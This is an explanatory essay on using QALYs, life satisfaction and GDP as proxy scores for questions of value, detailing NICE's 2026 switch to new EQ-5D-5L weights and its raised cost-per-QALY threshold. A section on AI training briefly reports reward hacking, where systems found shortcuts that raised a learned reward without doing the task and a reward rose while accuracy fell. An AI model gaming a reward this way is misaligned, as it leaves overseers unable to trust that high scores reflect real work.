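# QALYs, life satisfaction and GDP as proxy checkers for questions of value

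## Why people want a score for questions of value

Governments, health agencies and researchers regularly have to compare outcomes that share no unit, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one, or a richer country against a more contented one. Three measures can help. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health. Life satisfaction is people's survey rating, from 0 to 10, of how satisfied they are with their lives. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period.

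People can use QALYs, life satisfaction and GDP as proxy checkers, even though none of them defines a good decision. A proxy checker is a test that is easy to run and whose score stands in for a direct judgment of whether an answer is good. It is easiest to see why people want such a test by looking at a field that has a real one.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one with every step checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice software, such as Lean, checks them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification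 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several checking programs, some by third parties, had confirmed the proof.

A health ministry with a fixed sum left in its budget might have to choose between more hip replacements, a cancer drug that gives patients a few extra months, and therapy for depressed teenagers. Parts of this question can be checked. A trial can measure how many months the drug adds, and an accountant can confirm the bill. But no program takes the case for each option as input and outputs the right one, and nobody knows how to break "this is the better use of the money" into steps small enough for a stranger to verify one at a time.

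Even in mathematics, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a statement, and people have to make sure that the statement is the one they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other proofs have had weaker checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, the code for around 38 of them never states the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who heard only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that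 the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

For questions of value, the main difficulty is knowing whether a score measures the right thing. A clerk can add up QALYs correctly without knowing whether more QALYs is what the ministry meant by "better", or what it should have meant. To find out, someone would have to compare the total with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, if there is one.

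### Why AI training favors answers that are cheap to check

AI developers also want a score, because they use one in reinforcement learning. An AI system produces answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call the reward verifiable when a program can compute it, for example by comparing a final answer with a known solution or by running code against test cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as often less noisy than human preferences, though they usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality".

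Narrow or not, they work. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer DeepSeek-AI trained a language model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with fixed rules as the only source of reward. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The rules scored all of them, and the effect of each answer on training depended on how it compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

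Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The rules therefore only need to separate better answers from worse ones, but they had to score about 5.3 million answers over the run (10,400 steps with 512 answers each). At one minute per answer, a person would need about 44 working years to do the same. Over the run, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

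Training like this is an extreme case of optimization pressure, which is how hard a person, institution or AI system searches for whatever raises a score. Five million graded attempts apply far more of it than a hospital manager trying to meet a target. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models (neural networks that predict which answers people would prefer) out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen systems in training find shortcuts that raised the predicted score without doing the task. For general helpfulness, which it had no rule for grading, it used a learned model built from 66,000 pairs of answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, since longer exposure risked the same shortcuts. *DeepSeek-R1* calls large-scale training of this kind "an open challenge" for tasks without a reliable grader, such as writing.

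The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the pattern as a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. It lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. The rule is an informal generalization not based on measurement, but the conditions are a useful checklist for the ministry's problem. People do not agree on what a good health budget is, and if the real test is how patients fare over the following decades, checking is also far too slow. The essay gives a similar example, a novel diet that takes one sentence to propose and years to test on a population.

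The list also helps explain the appeal of the three metrics. Once the data are in a table, a computer can total the QALYs for thousands of possible budgets in seconds and rank them all. That meets three of the five conditions with little effort. The other two, agreement on what counts as good and a close correlation between the score and the quality of the solution, were the hard ones from the start.

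### Three tests for a proxy checker

A number that stands in for a judgment of value has to pass three tests:

1. The cost test: someone can compute the score cheaply, for many options.
2. The tracking test: options with higher scores are in fact better, at least as a rule.
3. The pressure test: the score goes on tracking what matters once people or AI systems start searching for ways to raise it.

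*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for scoring the behavior of robots and found that credibility falls as availability rises. A person who watches the robot gives the verdict closest to the intended task, but a person's time is expensive. Signals that the robot's software already computes take almost no extra effort to collect, but they describe the software more than the task. The survey also found that researchers validate a scoring method in three ways: they compare it with human labels, measure how well a robot performs after training on it, or search for cases where the score is wrong. Robotics has the advantage that researchers can observe the outcome directly, such as whether a cup ended up on the shelf.

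A checker may still be useful even if it tracks its target much less closely. Most real-world tasks have no programmatic check, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, and developers now often use rubrics instead, lists of criteria that an AI grader marks as met or unmet. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how good that grader has to be. They distinguish an oracle that always returns the truth, which nobody has, from expensive AI judges that serve as the reference and cheap AI graders that supply the reward. They trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions with various graders, then had the expensive judges score the results. One grader cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, against $133.20 for one of the expensive judges, and on average produced 95% of the improvement that the best grader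 did. Very weak graders could do harm, and one left the smallest model scoring well below where it had started.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a rough metric, but it depends on having a trusted reference. Plesner and colleagues could measure the shortfall because they had expensive judges to compare against, and they acknowledge that those judges may share biases. It is much less clear who or what could serve as the reference for the ministry.

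An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to questions of value. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, started from the premise that a model that argues well about moral dilemmas will also judge them well. They had a small language model write eight competing arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the winners earned the reward. This checker was easy to run and seemed to work fairly well. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the model picked the human favorite in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a stable verdict.

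After training, the model was more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous scenarios changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%, and it used "must" and "should" much more often. The reward's ratings of argument quality had been similar to people's, but raising the reward did not improve the model's moral judgment on any of the measures used. The model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%), and matched fables to their morals slightly less accurately (53.4%, down from 56.5%). This was one small model, and a quiz on fables is itself a rough proxy for moral judgment.

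A verifiable reward can also fail under optimization pressure. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training runs that went wrong, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target, a tendency economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law.

### Two explanations for the missing checker

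There are two possible explanations for why the ministry has no checker for questions of value. The first is that these questions have no ground truth. People have preferences and commitments, which can be more or less coherent, but there is no further fact for a checker to match. The second is that there is a ground truth but it is hard to find, because the evidence is spread over decades and many lives, and weighing it takes long reflection by people who start out disagreeing.

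The current state of moral testing in AI is consistent with both explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI systems, states that no broadly applicable ground-truth data exist for the norms that different moral theories endorse, so each benchmark builds its own. *MoReBench* (2025), one of the more careful efforts, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. Their judgments could be a slow and expensive way to detect right answers, as the costly-test explanation implies, or only informed opinions, as the no-answer explanation implies.

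Agreement doesn't settle the matter either, although the essay on verifier's law defines "objective truth" as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. Everyone in a country can agree to drive on the left without having discovered anything. A question can also have a true answer that nobody has established yet. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have not concluded from the lack of a proof that it is neither true nor false.

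The two explanations lead to different expectations about metrics. If questions of value have no answers, two well-made metrics could rank the same budgets differently even after every factual question had been resolved. Two countries could give the same illness different weights without either being mistaken. The tracking test would then only check whether a score tracks what a particular group cares about, and changing the metric would be a change of policy rather than the correction of an error.

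If questions of value have answers that are hard to test, then metrics built from different kinds of data should agree more as measurement improves and people have longer to think, at least in the clearer cases. It should also sometimes be possible to show that a metric is wrong, just as a long trial can show that a diet is unhealthy.

Neither expectation can be tested cleanly. Metrics could converge because the people who built them had similar upbringings, and they could stay apart because the question is hard. Each explanation may also be right about some questions. Everyone can accept that there is an answer to how many months the cancer drug adds, but people dispute how those months compare with a teenager's recovery.

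### Informing a judgment and replacing it

How much a metric's faults matter depends heavily on how people use the score. A ministry official deciding whether to fund a cancer drug can weigh its cost per QALY alongside patients' testimony and the ministry's legal duties. If the ministry instead adopts a rule that funds every treatment below a certain price per QALY and refuses the rest, the metric replaces the official's judgment.

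A metric with known blind spots can still be useful when it only informs a decision, because the person deciding may notice when the score is wrong. When the score replaces that person's judgment, its blind spots pass straight into the decisions. The pressure test also matters far more, because everyone with a stake in the outcome knows exactly which number to raise. Which role a score plays depends on how people use it in practice, whatever the official procedure. If an official is free to depart from the score but hasn't done so in ten years, it is hard to distinguish this from a rule that the score decides.

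AI systems can also use metrics in both roles. A chatbot that cites a GDP forecast in its advice leaves the reader to decide how much weight to give it. In training, however, nobody could have reviewed 5.3 million reward scores and overruled the bad ones. People exercised judgment when they chose the reward and, for the helpfulness model, when they limited training to 400 steps.

More rigorous checking does not remove that choice. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes to test the behavior of AI systems against explicit ethical properties with declared priorities, and it concedes that such properties "cannot determine which ethics society ought to choose". They can make a chosen ethics transparent and testable. Similarly, a ministry that bases every funding decision solely on QALYs has still made one value judgment, the choice of the QALY, which it then applies to all later cases.

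## How a QALY is calculated

A ministry that bases its decisions on QALYs also adopts the smaller value judgments used to construct them. Health economists had to decide which parts of health to record, whose opinion of illness to use, whether a life can be worse than death, and how to compare a healthy year now with one a decade away. Most of these decisions affect the health weight, the number that multiplies each year of life.

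The choice of health weights can greatly change how good value a drug appears to be. In August 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to pay for, replaced the table of weights it uses to calculate QALYs. Under the new table, some drugs are better value than before and others are much worse, although the drugs work as well as they did before.

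### From a patient to a health state

NICE prefers to measure adults' health with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire from EuroQol, a nonprofit research foundation. Patients rate their health that day in five domains: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, offers three answers in each domain (no, some or extreme problems). In 2009 EuroQol released a version with five answers (no, slight, moderate, severe or extreme problems).

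The answers form a five-digit code. Someone who has slight trouble walking and no other problem is in state 21111, and the worst possible state is 55555. Three levels in five domains allow 243 states, and five levels allow 3,125.

The choice of domains in the EQ-5D is a value judgment. Anyone who reports no problems in any of the five gets a weight of 1, whatever else is wrong with them. Hearing, sight and fatigue have no questions of their own, so they count only if they affect a patient's answers about activities, pain or mood. NICE uses the EQ-5D by default, but accepts evidence from other questionnaires when a company can show that the EQ-5D suits a condition poorly.

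The number of answers each question offers also affects the result. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, analyzed two national surveys. In 2014, 59.6% of adults reported full health on the three-level version, compared with 44.6% in 2017 on the five-level version. The surveys covered different people three years apart, so part of the drop may be real, but earlier studies had also found that the five-level version picks up mild problems that the three-level version misses.

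### How the public sets the weights

A code like 21111 must be converted into a weight before it can be multiplied by years of life. Researchers do this using the time trade-off method. They interview members of the public to find out how much life people would give up to avoid each health state. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the interviews behind England's current weights.

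The interviewer describes a state and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the respondent finds the two equally good. Suppose a respondent settles on seven years. She would give up three years of life to be rid of the problems, and her weight for the state is 0.7:

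weight = healthy years judged equally good / 10

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, so even zero years of full health is better to them than those ten years. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many years of full health would be as good as the whole twenty. A respondent who answers six would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the weight is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4. The lowest weight the interview can record is −1, from someone who would give up all ten healthy years. Because that person has no more years to trade, the planned statistical models treat the answer as "−1 or lower".

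If a patient's state has a negative weight, such as −0.4, a drug that keeps the patient alive in that state for another year reduces the total number of QALYs. Researchers could set a floor at zero, but that would overrule respondents who said they would prefer death. Without a floor, life in the state is counted as worse than death based on the average opinion of people who mostly are not in it. Cheng and colleagues found that 1.2% of adults in the 2017 survey had a negative weight on the new table. The survey covered only private households, so it missed people in care homes.

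According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, nearly all by video. Each adult valued ten health states. The study design included only 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and a statistical model estimates the values of the rest. The resulting table, called a value set, gives every state its health weight.

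The older UK value set for the three-level version, published in 1997, shows how such a table works. Every state starts at 1, and each problem lowers the weight. Having any problem subtracts 0.081. Some pain subtracts a further 0.123, so a person with some pain and no other problem has a weight of 0.796. Extreme pain subtracts 0.386 instead of 0.123, and any state with at least one extreme problem has a further 0.269 deducted once, so a person with extreme pain and no other problem has a weight of 0.264. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, point out that the 0.269 deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states, and that all but one of those have weights below 0.5.

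Adding up deductions like this assumes that depression takes the same amount off a person's health whether or not the person is also in pain. Rowen and colleagues judged this good enough for a value set, since testing every combination would mean asking people about far more health states than they could. They also decided against separate tables for people with different preferences. If half the public dreads pain and the other half dreads losing independence, everyone's QALYs are based on a compromise that may not match the preferences of either group.

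A discrete choice experiment is a simpler kind of interview in which respondents see two states and pick the better one. Their choices show which problems people find worse, but not how any state compares with being dead, so researchers have to combine them with a method such as the time trade-off. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) did this for England in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, with ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices per person. After reviewers criticized how the team had merged the two kinds of data, the steering group for the new survey dropped discrete choices.

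This gives England two tables for the same questionnaire, built from interviews with fairly similar populations about a decade apart. Cheng and colleagues used both to score the same 7,169 people's answers. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 on the new table and 0.885 on the earlier one. Among people who described their health as very bad, however, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313, mostly because the tables treat severe pain differently. The weights for the worst state are −0.567 and −0.285. In the terms of the tracking test, the tables agree about people who are fairly well but not about those for whom the weights matter most. Cheng and colleagues caution that such gaps do not show which table is more accurate, because there is no external standard for comparison.

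### From weights to QALYs

Once there is a value set, the rest is arithmetic:

QALYs = w₀ + w₁/(1 + r) + w₂/(1 + r)² + … + wₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here w₀ is the patient's health weight in the first year, w₁ is the weight in the second, and so on to the last year of life. The discount rate is r. A treatment's benefit is the total with the treatment minus the total without it. If r is zero, four years at a weight of 0.5 and two years in full health each come to two QALYs.

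The formula assumes that people trade years for quality at a constant rate. If a respondent would accept seven healthy years in place of ten bad ones, the formula assumes they would also accept seven healthy months in place of ten bad months, and 21 healthy years in place of 30 bad ones. Real preferences may well be less regular. A person might put up with severe pain for six months to see a grandchild born but refuse to bear it for ten years, and someone with one year left might not give up a single day for any relief. The formula also values each year separately before adding them up, so the order of good and bad years makes no difference.

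Discounting makes later years count for less. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year, so a year of full health ten years from now counts as 0.71 of a QALY. A drug that raises a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.3 for ten years therefore adds about 2.6 QALYs instead of 3.

The usual argument for discounting future health is consistency with money. Analysts discount future costs, so if they left future health at full value, almost any program would look better each time the ministry postponed it by a year. The argument against discounting is that a year free of pain is worth no less to the patient when it comes later. Discounting also greatly reduces the calculated value of prevention, where the spending comes decades before the benefit. It can also count impatience twice. A respondent who cares little about the distant future will readily give up the last years of an imagined life, which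 lowers the weight even if the illness itself doesn't bother her much, and discounting then reduces the value of future health again.

### Whose view of an illness counts

Members of the public judge how bad each health state is, including the states that patients report being in. NICE's manuals require the weights to come from a representative sample of the UK population, using a method in which people make choices. Some respondents will have been ill themselves, and the new survey deliberately included people with health problems, but most respondents are imagining most of the states. Patients also rate their own health on the EQ-5D, from 0 (the worst health they can imagine) to 100 (the best), but this rating isn't used to calculate the QALY.

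The choice matters because people who live with a condition often rate it higher than people who imagine it. Kidney dialysis and colostomies are standard examples. The gap varies with the condition and how the question is asked, and some comparisons find little or none.

Adaptation is one explanation. Over months or years, patients learn new ways of doing things, change their plans, and come to value what they can still do more. Healthy people tend to picture the loss itself and forget how much of an ordinary day would stay the same. On this account, the patients' ratings are right and the public's are too low. But patients may also use the scale differently. Someone who has had terrible pain for years may mark as "moderate" what a newcomer would mark as "severe", so the higher rating would reflect a change in what the words mean rather than a better life.

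People who favor public weights argue that the public pays for the NHS and is fairly impartial, because most of its members don't know which illness they will get. Patients' organizations would have an interest in the result if their members' answers set the weights. Patients may also have resigned themselves to their condition. Someone who has given up hope of walking may report being content, but few would conclude that a treatment to restore walking is worth little. People who favor patients' weights reply that patients know the condition from experience, and that a guess made out of fear is a bad basis for policy. Disabled people have particular reason to object when strangers give their lives a low value.

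A higher weight for a condition makes it more valuable to extend the lives of people who have it and less valuable to cure them, so neither the public's weights nor the patients' own always favor patients. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5 and the people who have it give it 0.8. Using the patients' weight raises the value of an extra year of life with the condition from 0.5 to 0.8 QALYs, but lowers the value of a cure from 0.5 to 0.2 QALYs a year.

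### The 2026 switch from three levels to five

For more than two decades, NICE's QALYs relied on the three-level questionnaire and on interviews from the early 1990s. Researchers running clinical trials gradually moved to the five-level version, but NICE had no weights it trusted for that version. It rejected the table of weights by Devlin and colleagues because too many respondents had given round answers (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and some had valued worse states above milder ones. Devlin's team disputed some of these criticisms. As a stopgap, analysts statistically converted patients' five-level answers into three-level ones and applied the old weights.

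The new value set came out in the spring of 2026, and NICE consulted on it from April 15 to May 13. On August 27, NICE adopted the value set in an interim methods statement. According to Cheng and colleagues, standard analyses for adults must now use the five-level questionnaire and the new UK weights, and the statement overrides NICE's existing manuals. In April, NICE had proposed to apply the new weights only to evaluations that started after the change, and not to reopen old decisions just because the weights had changed.

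Full health is 1 on both tables, and the worst state only moved from −0.594 to −0.567. But Biz and colleagues calculated that the average weight across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Pain still counts the most of the five dimensions. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the health economics research organization OHE, reports that problems with anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and problems with mobility and self-care for relatively less.

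The two tables also rank many pairs of health states in opposite orders. Biz and colleagues found this by matching the 243 old states with their closest equivalents on the new questionnaire. A treatment that moves a patient from one state in such a pair to the other counts as an improvement on one table and a deterioration on the other.

To estimate the practical effect, Biz and colleagues replaced only the health weights in the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They could not give the original patients a new questionnaire, so they converted the old weights with a statistical model based on about 50,000 people who had filled in both versions.

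| Type of drug | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other drugs that extend life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other drugs that improve life without extending it | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The two columns of percentages give largely the same information, because cost per QALY is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs. If the extra cost stays the same and the extra QALYs fall by 37.5%, the cost per QALY rises by 60%. The direction of change was the same for every cancer drug in the sample and for every drug that only improved quality of life.

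### Why a compressed scale favors longer life

Nearly all the weights in the 39 decisions went up, and the lowest went up the most. The weights for the states that patients live in are now closer to each other and to the weight for full health, while the weight for being dead is still 0.

This change increases the QALYs from extending a life and reduces the QALYs from improving one. The QALYs from extending a life are the added years multiplied by the weight of the state in which the patient lives them, so a higher weight means more QALYs. The QALYs from improving a life are the years multiplied by the difference between two weights, and these differences have shrunk.

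Two invented drugs show how much compressing the scale can matter. Drug A costs £90,000 and raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.30 to 0.60 for ten years. Drug B costs £45,000 and gives a patient two more years of life at 0.60. Suppose the compressed scale changes the weight of 0.30 to 0.50 and the weight of 0.60 to 0.69. The table ignores discounting.

| | Old weights | Compressed weights |
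|---|---|---|
| Drug A: QALYs gained | 10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 3.0 | 10 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 1.9 |
| Drug A: cost per QALY | £30,000 | about £47,400 |
| Drug B: QALYs gained | 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.69 = 1.38 |
| Drug B: cost per QALY | £37,500 | about £32,600 |

NICE now uses a limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At £35,000, drug A passes and drug B fails under the old weights. The compressed weights reverse both results, although the drugs' effects on patients haven't changed.

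Biz and colleagues attribute the difference between the tables to different participants, interview methods and statistical models, as well as a questionnaire with more answers. Nobody has separated these causes, so nobody knows how much of the 37.5% comes from the British public changing its mind since the 1990s and how much from researchers changing their methods. If the new table describes what people care about, then for decades the NHS was paying too much for relief from severe symptoms and too little for added years.

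### Which patients could lose, and why NICE went ahead

The drugs in the sample that did worse treat migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnea, chronic drooling, alopecia and several skin diseases, including psoriasis and eczema. For *Modular update* (2026), an assessment of the effects on equality, NICE staff searched 214 recent appraisals and found 29 other treatments that improve life without extending it. These are for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, endometriosis, asthma and hearing loss.

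Many of these conditions can count as disabilities in British law. NICE acknowledged that the change was likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on disabled people whose treatments don't prolong life, and that it might amount to indirect discrimination. Other disabled people stand to gain, including those with cancer, pulmonary fibrosis or lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. NICE promised to tell its committees who might lose. It also planned to remind them that they may accept other measures of quality of life and have some leeway on cost when a treatment reduces health inequality.

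NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the review it published for the consultation, sets out the case for adopting the new weights. The old weights came from a population with a different makeup, different medicine and a different awareness of illness. The five-level questionnaire is more sensitive, and the new weights apply to it without the translation step. Interview and modeling methods have improved, and an independent team checked the data throughout the new study. NICE concluded that the new set gives "a more accurate depiction of current societal preferences".

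It also expected the harm to be limited. The sample included only 11 decisions on quality-of-life drugs, too few to represent all such treatments. Most of those drugs produce very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut can greatly reduce the cost per QALY, and NICE's confidential price data suggested that few patients would lose access. This depends on whether companies cut their prices. The median rise in cost per QALY for these drugs was 59%, and a company would have to cut the drug's extra cost by about 37% to offset it. That is a smaller share of the full price when the drug replaces an expensive alternative, but it is still a real concession.

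Drug companies are more worried. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which represents them, checked 71 appraisals itself. Lamb (2026) reports for the association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the pattern is the same as the one Biz and colleagues found, and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them. Drug companies have a financial interest in higher cost-effectiveness scores, though the switch also raises the scores of some of their products.

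NICE's main reason for using the new weights is that they reflect what the public wants, but that depends on what the interviewers asked. In a time trade-off, people consider their own health and their own remaining years. OHE points out that they may answer differently when asked how the health service should spend its money. In several studies of end-of-life care, many people who were asked as citizens wanted the NHS to put better quality of life ahead of longer survival, whereas the new weights shift NICE's calculations towards longer survival.

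## How QALYs decide what gets funded

QALYs lead to a funding decision only when someone compares them with a price. NICE uses the extra cost per QALY gained, compared with the care patients already get. If a drug costs £60,000 more than existing treatment and adds two QALYs, its cost per QALY is £30,000. NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which for about 20 years was a range of £20,000 to £30,000. As NICE described the system before it changed, a committee could recommend a drug that cost more than £20,000 per QALY only after considering how uncertain the evidence was and whether the QALYs had missed some of the benefit.

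The threshold doesn't cap what the NHS spends on a patient, so a drug can cost far more than £30,000 a year and still pass if it replaces a treatment that costs almost as much.

### What the threshold is supposed to measure

The NHS has to pay for the drugs that NICE recommends out of its existing budget, so a drug that costs more than the care it replaces takes money from other services. The health that other patients lose as a result is the opportunity cost. If those services produce one QALY for every k pounds, the drug's overall effect on health is:

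net QALYs = extra QALYs − extra cost / k

The result is positive whenever the drug's cost per QALY is below k. If NICE knew k and used it as the threshold, a pass would mean that the drug adds more health than it displaces. For the drug that costs £60,000 more and adds two QALYs, everything depends on k:

| Cost of producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS (k) | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net QALYs |
|---|---|---|
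| £13,000 | 4.6 | −2.6 |
| £30,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| £35,000 | 1.7 | +0.3 |

Nobody had good evidence on k when NICE was founded, and the original range came from the judgment of the people who set it up. Health economists have since estimated k from how death rates respond to health spending. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) puts k at about £13,000 and reports that studies using different methods and data all find a figure well below £20,000. It also cites an estimate that the drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused other patients to lose 1.25 million more QALYs than the drugs produced.

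NICE answered that the effect on other services varies, and that some of the drugs it recommends cost much less per QALY than the limit. The losses are also hard to see. Charlton and colleagues point out in *NICE's new methods* that nobody knows exactly how the NHS finds the money for a new drug or which patients go without. A journalist can interview the people a cancer drug would help, but not the people who would have had an earlier scan if the NHS hadn't bought it.

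### How the threshold rose in 2026

In the same account of its system, NICE said the thresholds were fixed until the end of 2028 under the government's pricing agreement with drug companies. But in April 2026, NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 on the government's instructions.

The rise was part of a trade deal the UK negotiated with the United States in December 2025. According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, British drug exports to the US will face no tariffs for at least three years, and in return the UK will raise its spending on medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP. Citing press reports and statements in Parliament, Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute the rise to intense pressure from the US government and warnings from large drug companies that they would invest elsewhere.

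NICE (2026) expects to approve three to five more medicines, or new uses of medicines, each year. It already recommends 91% of those it evaluates. Its chief executive, Jonathan Benger, argued that ministers should decide how much the health service spends on health and medicines because taxpayers fund it. OHE similarly argues that the threshold should reflect what society wants, which may include attracting research and supporting economic growth as well as gaining health, and that elected ministers are arguably the right people to weigh these aims. OHE also welcomes an official way to change the threshold, which had stayed the same for two decades, but asks whether any evidence supported the new range.

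Drug companies had argued that the threshold should at least keep up with inflation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that a threshold based on opportunity cost depends on what the NHS would otherwise do with the money. It isn't a price, and it can fall as well as rise.

They also object that nobody assessed how much health other patients would lose. They cite an estimate that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines in England would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs each year. That implies the NHS could otherwise have bought QALYs for about £8,300 each. If each QALY cost £13,000 instead, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs, so it is clearer that other patients would lose health than how much they would lose.

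Some of the money may go to higher prices rather than additional treatments. A company whose drug adds two QALYs could previously charge up to £60,000 more than existing care and stay within the range, and can now charge up to £70,000 more. For drugs that improve life without extending it, however, the 17% higher limit offsets only part of the 59% median rise in cost per QALY from the new health weights.

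The trade deal didn't change any drug's cost per QALY, so the ranking of drugs by value is as informative as before, but the deal did change what it means for a drug to pass. If the threshold is an estimate of what the NHS gives up, it is a fact about hospitals and clinics that trade negotiators can't change. Ministers can reasonably set the threshold if it is instead the price the country is willing to pay, but then a drug that passes may still reduce the total health of the population. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues fear that the exercise will become "performative rather than informative", with analysts carefully calculating a ratio and then comparing it with a number from a tariff dispute. NICE could avoid some of this by publishing its best estimate of the health lost elsewhere alongside each decision, as Charlton and colleagues had already urged.

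### The objection from disability

In the basic calculation, a QALY counts the same whether the patient is rich or poor, famous or unknown. But a treatment can give some patients more QALYs than others.

Suppose two people will die soon without treatment and live for ten more years with it. One will be in full health. The other has a lasting disability that the treatment doesn't affect, which gives them a health weight of 0.6. Ignoring discounting, saving the first person produces 10 QALYs and saving the second produces 6. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the NHS could spend up to £350,000 on the first person but only £210,000 on the second, so a treatment that costs £250,000 would meet the threshold only for the first.

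NICE judges treatments for groups of patients and doesn't choose between individuals like this. The arithmetic matters when a drug extends the lives of people who will remain ill or disabled, because each year it adds counts for less than a year in full health.

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of this objection in 1987. A weight of 0.6 means that people facing ten years with a condition would give up four of them to be healthy. Harris argued that a choice between two futures for oneself doesn't justify a choice between two people. A disabled woman might trade four years for a cure, but she hasn't agreed that someone healthier should live in her place. If she dies, she loses everything she has, just as the other person would. Harris also called the rule double jeopardy, because she already has the disability and it then lowers her priority for rescue.

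Defenders of the QALY reply that the rule is impartial because it has no term for disability as such and counts the same gain in health equally for everyone. They argue that any limited budget requires trade-offs, and that since most people would give up some length of life for better health, a year in poor health must be worth less to them than a year in good health. The second patient's low weight also raises the value of a cure, which would add 4 QALYs over their ten years.

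Defenders of the QALY rule want impartiality between units of health, while Harris wanted impartiality between people who each want to go on living. Better measurement wouldn't settle this disagreement, since the two sides could agree on every health weight and still disagree about whom to save.

Negative weights make the objection harder to answer. Schneider (2020), in *The QALY is ableist*, imagines a patient, Alice, whose health state has a weight of −0.1. A free treatment that gave her ten more years would count as −1 QALY, so on this measure the NHS should refuse it even though Alice wants it. Alice may well enjoy her life. When researchers asked roughly 45,000 people in Sweden to value their own current health, the worst state came out at 0.340, compared with −0.594 on the old British table. Schneider also argues that members of the public who said they would rather die than be confined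 to bed never meant that the health service should let other people in that position die.

Schneider proposes that a longer life should never count as a loss. This would remove the penalty on Alice's treatment, but if her added years count as zero, the NHS still has no reason to pay for them.

A more generous fix gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's health. Both people in the first example would score 10. But suppose one drug gives disabled patients ten more years at 0.6, and another gives them ten more years at 0.9 because it also relieves their pain. The equal-years rule scores both drugs at 10, so the pain relief adds nothing to the score. Analysts may therefore report the equal-years total next to the QALY total, and someone has to decide which to follow when they conflict.

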